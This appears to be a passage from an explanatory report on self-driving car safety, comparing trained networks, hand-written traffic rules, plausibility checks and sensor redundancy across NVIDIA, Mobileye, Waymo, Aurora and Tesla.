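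With real perception, the detector also causes false alarms. Topan, Anand and colleagues, in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, give one unnecessary high-speed braking per 10,000 hours as an example of a target, not a measured result. At that rate, a person who drives an hour a day would experience one about every 27 years, but a fleet of a million cars, each driven an hour a day, would have 100 a day. Engineers can test for false alarms by replaying recorded sensor data and counting how often the program commands braking. They don't need to simulate how other traffic would react, because the unnecessary command already counts as a failure.

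Independent evidence is also better for emergency braking than for the newer systems. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as cars without them. It also found a reduction of about 27% in pedestrian crashes, but no benefit for pedestrians on dark roads without street lighting.

The CLA also earned five stars from Euro NCAP, an organisation that tests new cars. The rating is independent evidence of the car's crash protection and emergency functions, but weak evidence of how it drives through a city junction.

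### What each company trains and writes

| System | Trained | Written by hand | What the written part checks | Evidence from outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA DRIVE AV in the CLA | End-to-end driving; probably also the detectors in the classical stack | Traffic rules and limits | Whether the network's path is legal and safe | Euro NCAP rating; TÜV assessments of processes and electronics |
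| Mobileye | Recognition and depth from cameras | Safe-distance formulas | Distance to other vehicles | The formulas are public and anyone can check them |
| Waymo | Main driving models and part of the validation layer | Physical limits and traffic law | Every proposed path | Peer-reviewed crash comparison, by Waymo's own researchers |
| Aurora | Recognition and ranking of paths | Constraints on driving | Whether a path breaks a rule | Little beyond the company's own reports of its trips |
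| Tesla Full Self-Driving | Path from camera images | Not published in detail | Not published in detail | Reports of crashes under driver supervision |
| Typical emergency braking | Detection of vehicles and pedestrians | Time-to-contact rule | Whether the car must brake now | Track tests and crash statistics |

### Redundant sensors, algorithms and rules

Companies use "redundancy" to mean several kinds of protection. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) lists spare computers, different sensors and different software for NVIDIA's planned driverless cars. Within the software, a second way of detecting obstacles and a rule about where the car may drive protect against different faults.

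If mud covers the front camera, only another sensor can help. Radar or LiDAR can still detect a car ahead, as long as the software acts on their data. A single network that combines all the sensors may have learned to rely most on the camera, in which case the extra sensor adds less protection than expected from its hardware.

If the camera works but a network doesn't recognise an overturned truck, a different algorithm can help. Mobileye's depth measurement may detect that something rises above the road, even though no training image looked like it. This measurement doesn't help when the camera is covered. In the CLA, both stacks use the same sensors, so running different software doesn't protect them against a fault that affects all the sensors.

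If perception is correct but the planner chooses a forbidden turn, a written rule can block the turn, but it can't compensate for an obstacle that perception has missed. Rules can also be wrong, like the one that made Uber's test car delay braking for a second to avoid false alarms.

A car may therefore have two LiDARs, two networks and hundreds of rules, and still depend on a single program to recognise traffic lights. To find such weak points, an engineer has to trace each possible fault from the sensor to the brakes and identify what would still work.

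### Where written logic remains

The best-documented use of hand-written logic is to limit what the vehicle may do. NVIDIA, Mobileye, Waymo and Aurora describe such limits, although Waymo applies them partly with trained software. The quantities involved, such as speed, distance and braking, have units and obey known physical laws, so an engineer can state exactly what the program must do with them.

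Written rules also suit traffic law because, as Se notes, car makers want to adjust the rules for each region and regulators want to trace why a car acted as it did. If a state bans right turns at red lights, an engineer can change one rule and test its effect. With an end-to-end network, the company might have to retrain the model and repeat all its tests.

The evidence that production vehicles use hand-designed algorithms for geometry and tracking is less direct. NVIDIA's older safety report shows separate modules for calibrating the sensors, estimating the car's own movement and processing point clouds, and describes tracking objects over many images. Engineers commonly write such steps by hand because known equations describe a camera's position and a car's motion. But NVIDIA doesn't specify how it built each module, and Waymo's move to fewer, larger models suggests that neural networks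 may take over some of these steps too.

Plausibility checks are easier to keep separate. SMIRK rejects a pedestrian who appears to float in mid-air, and a similar check could flag a car that seems to jump 20 metres between two images. The program can detect this impossible movement without being able to recognise a car. It still needs a rule for handling the detection, which may be a false alarm or a real car reported in the wrong place. Deleting the detection would be dangerous if the car is real.
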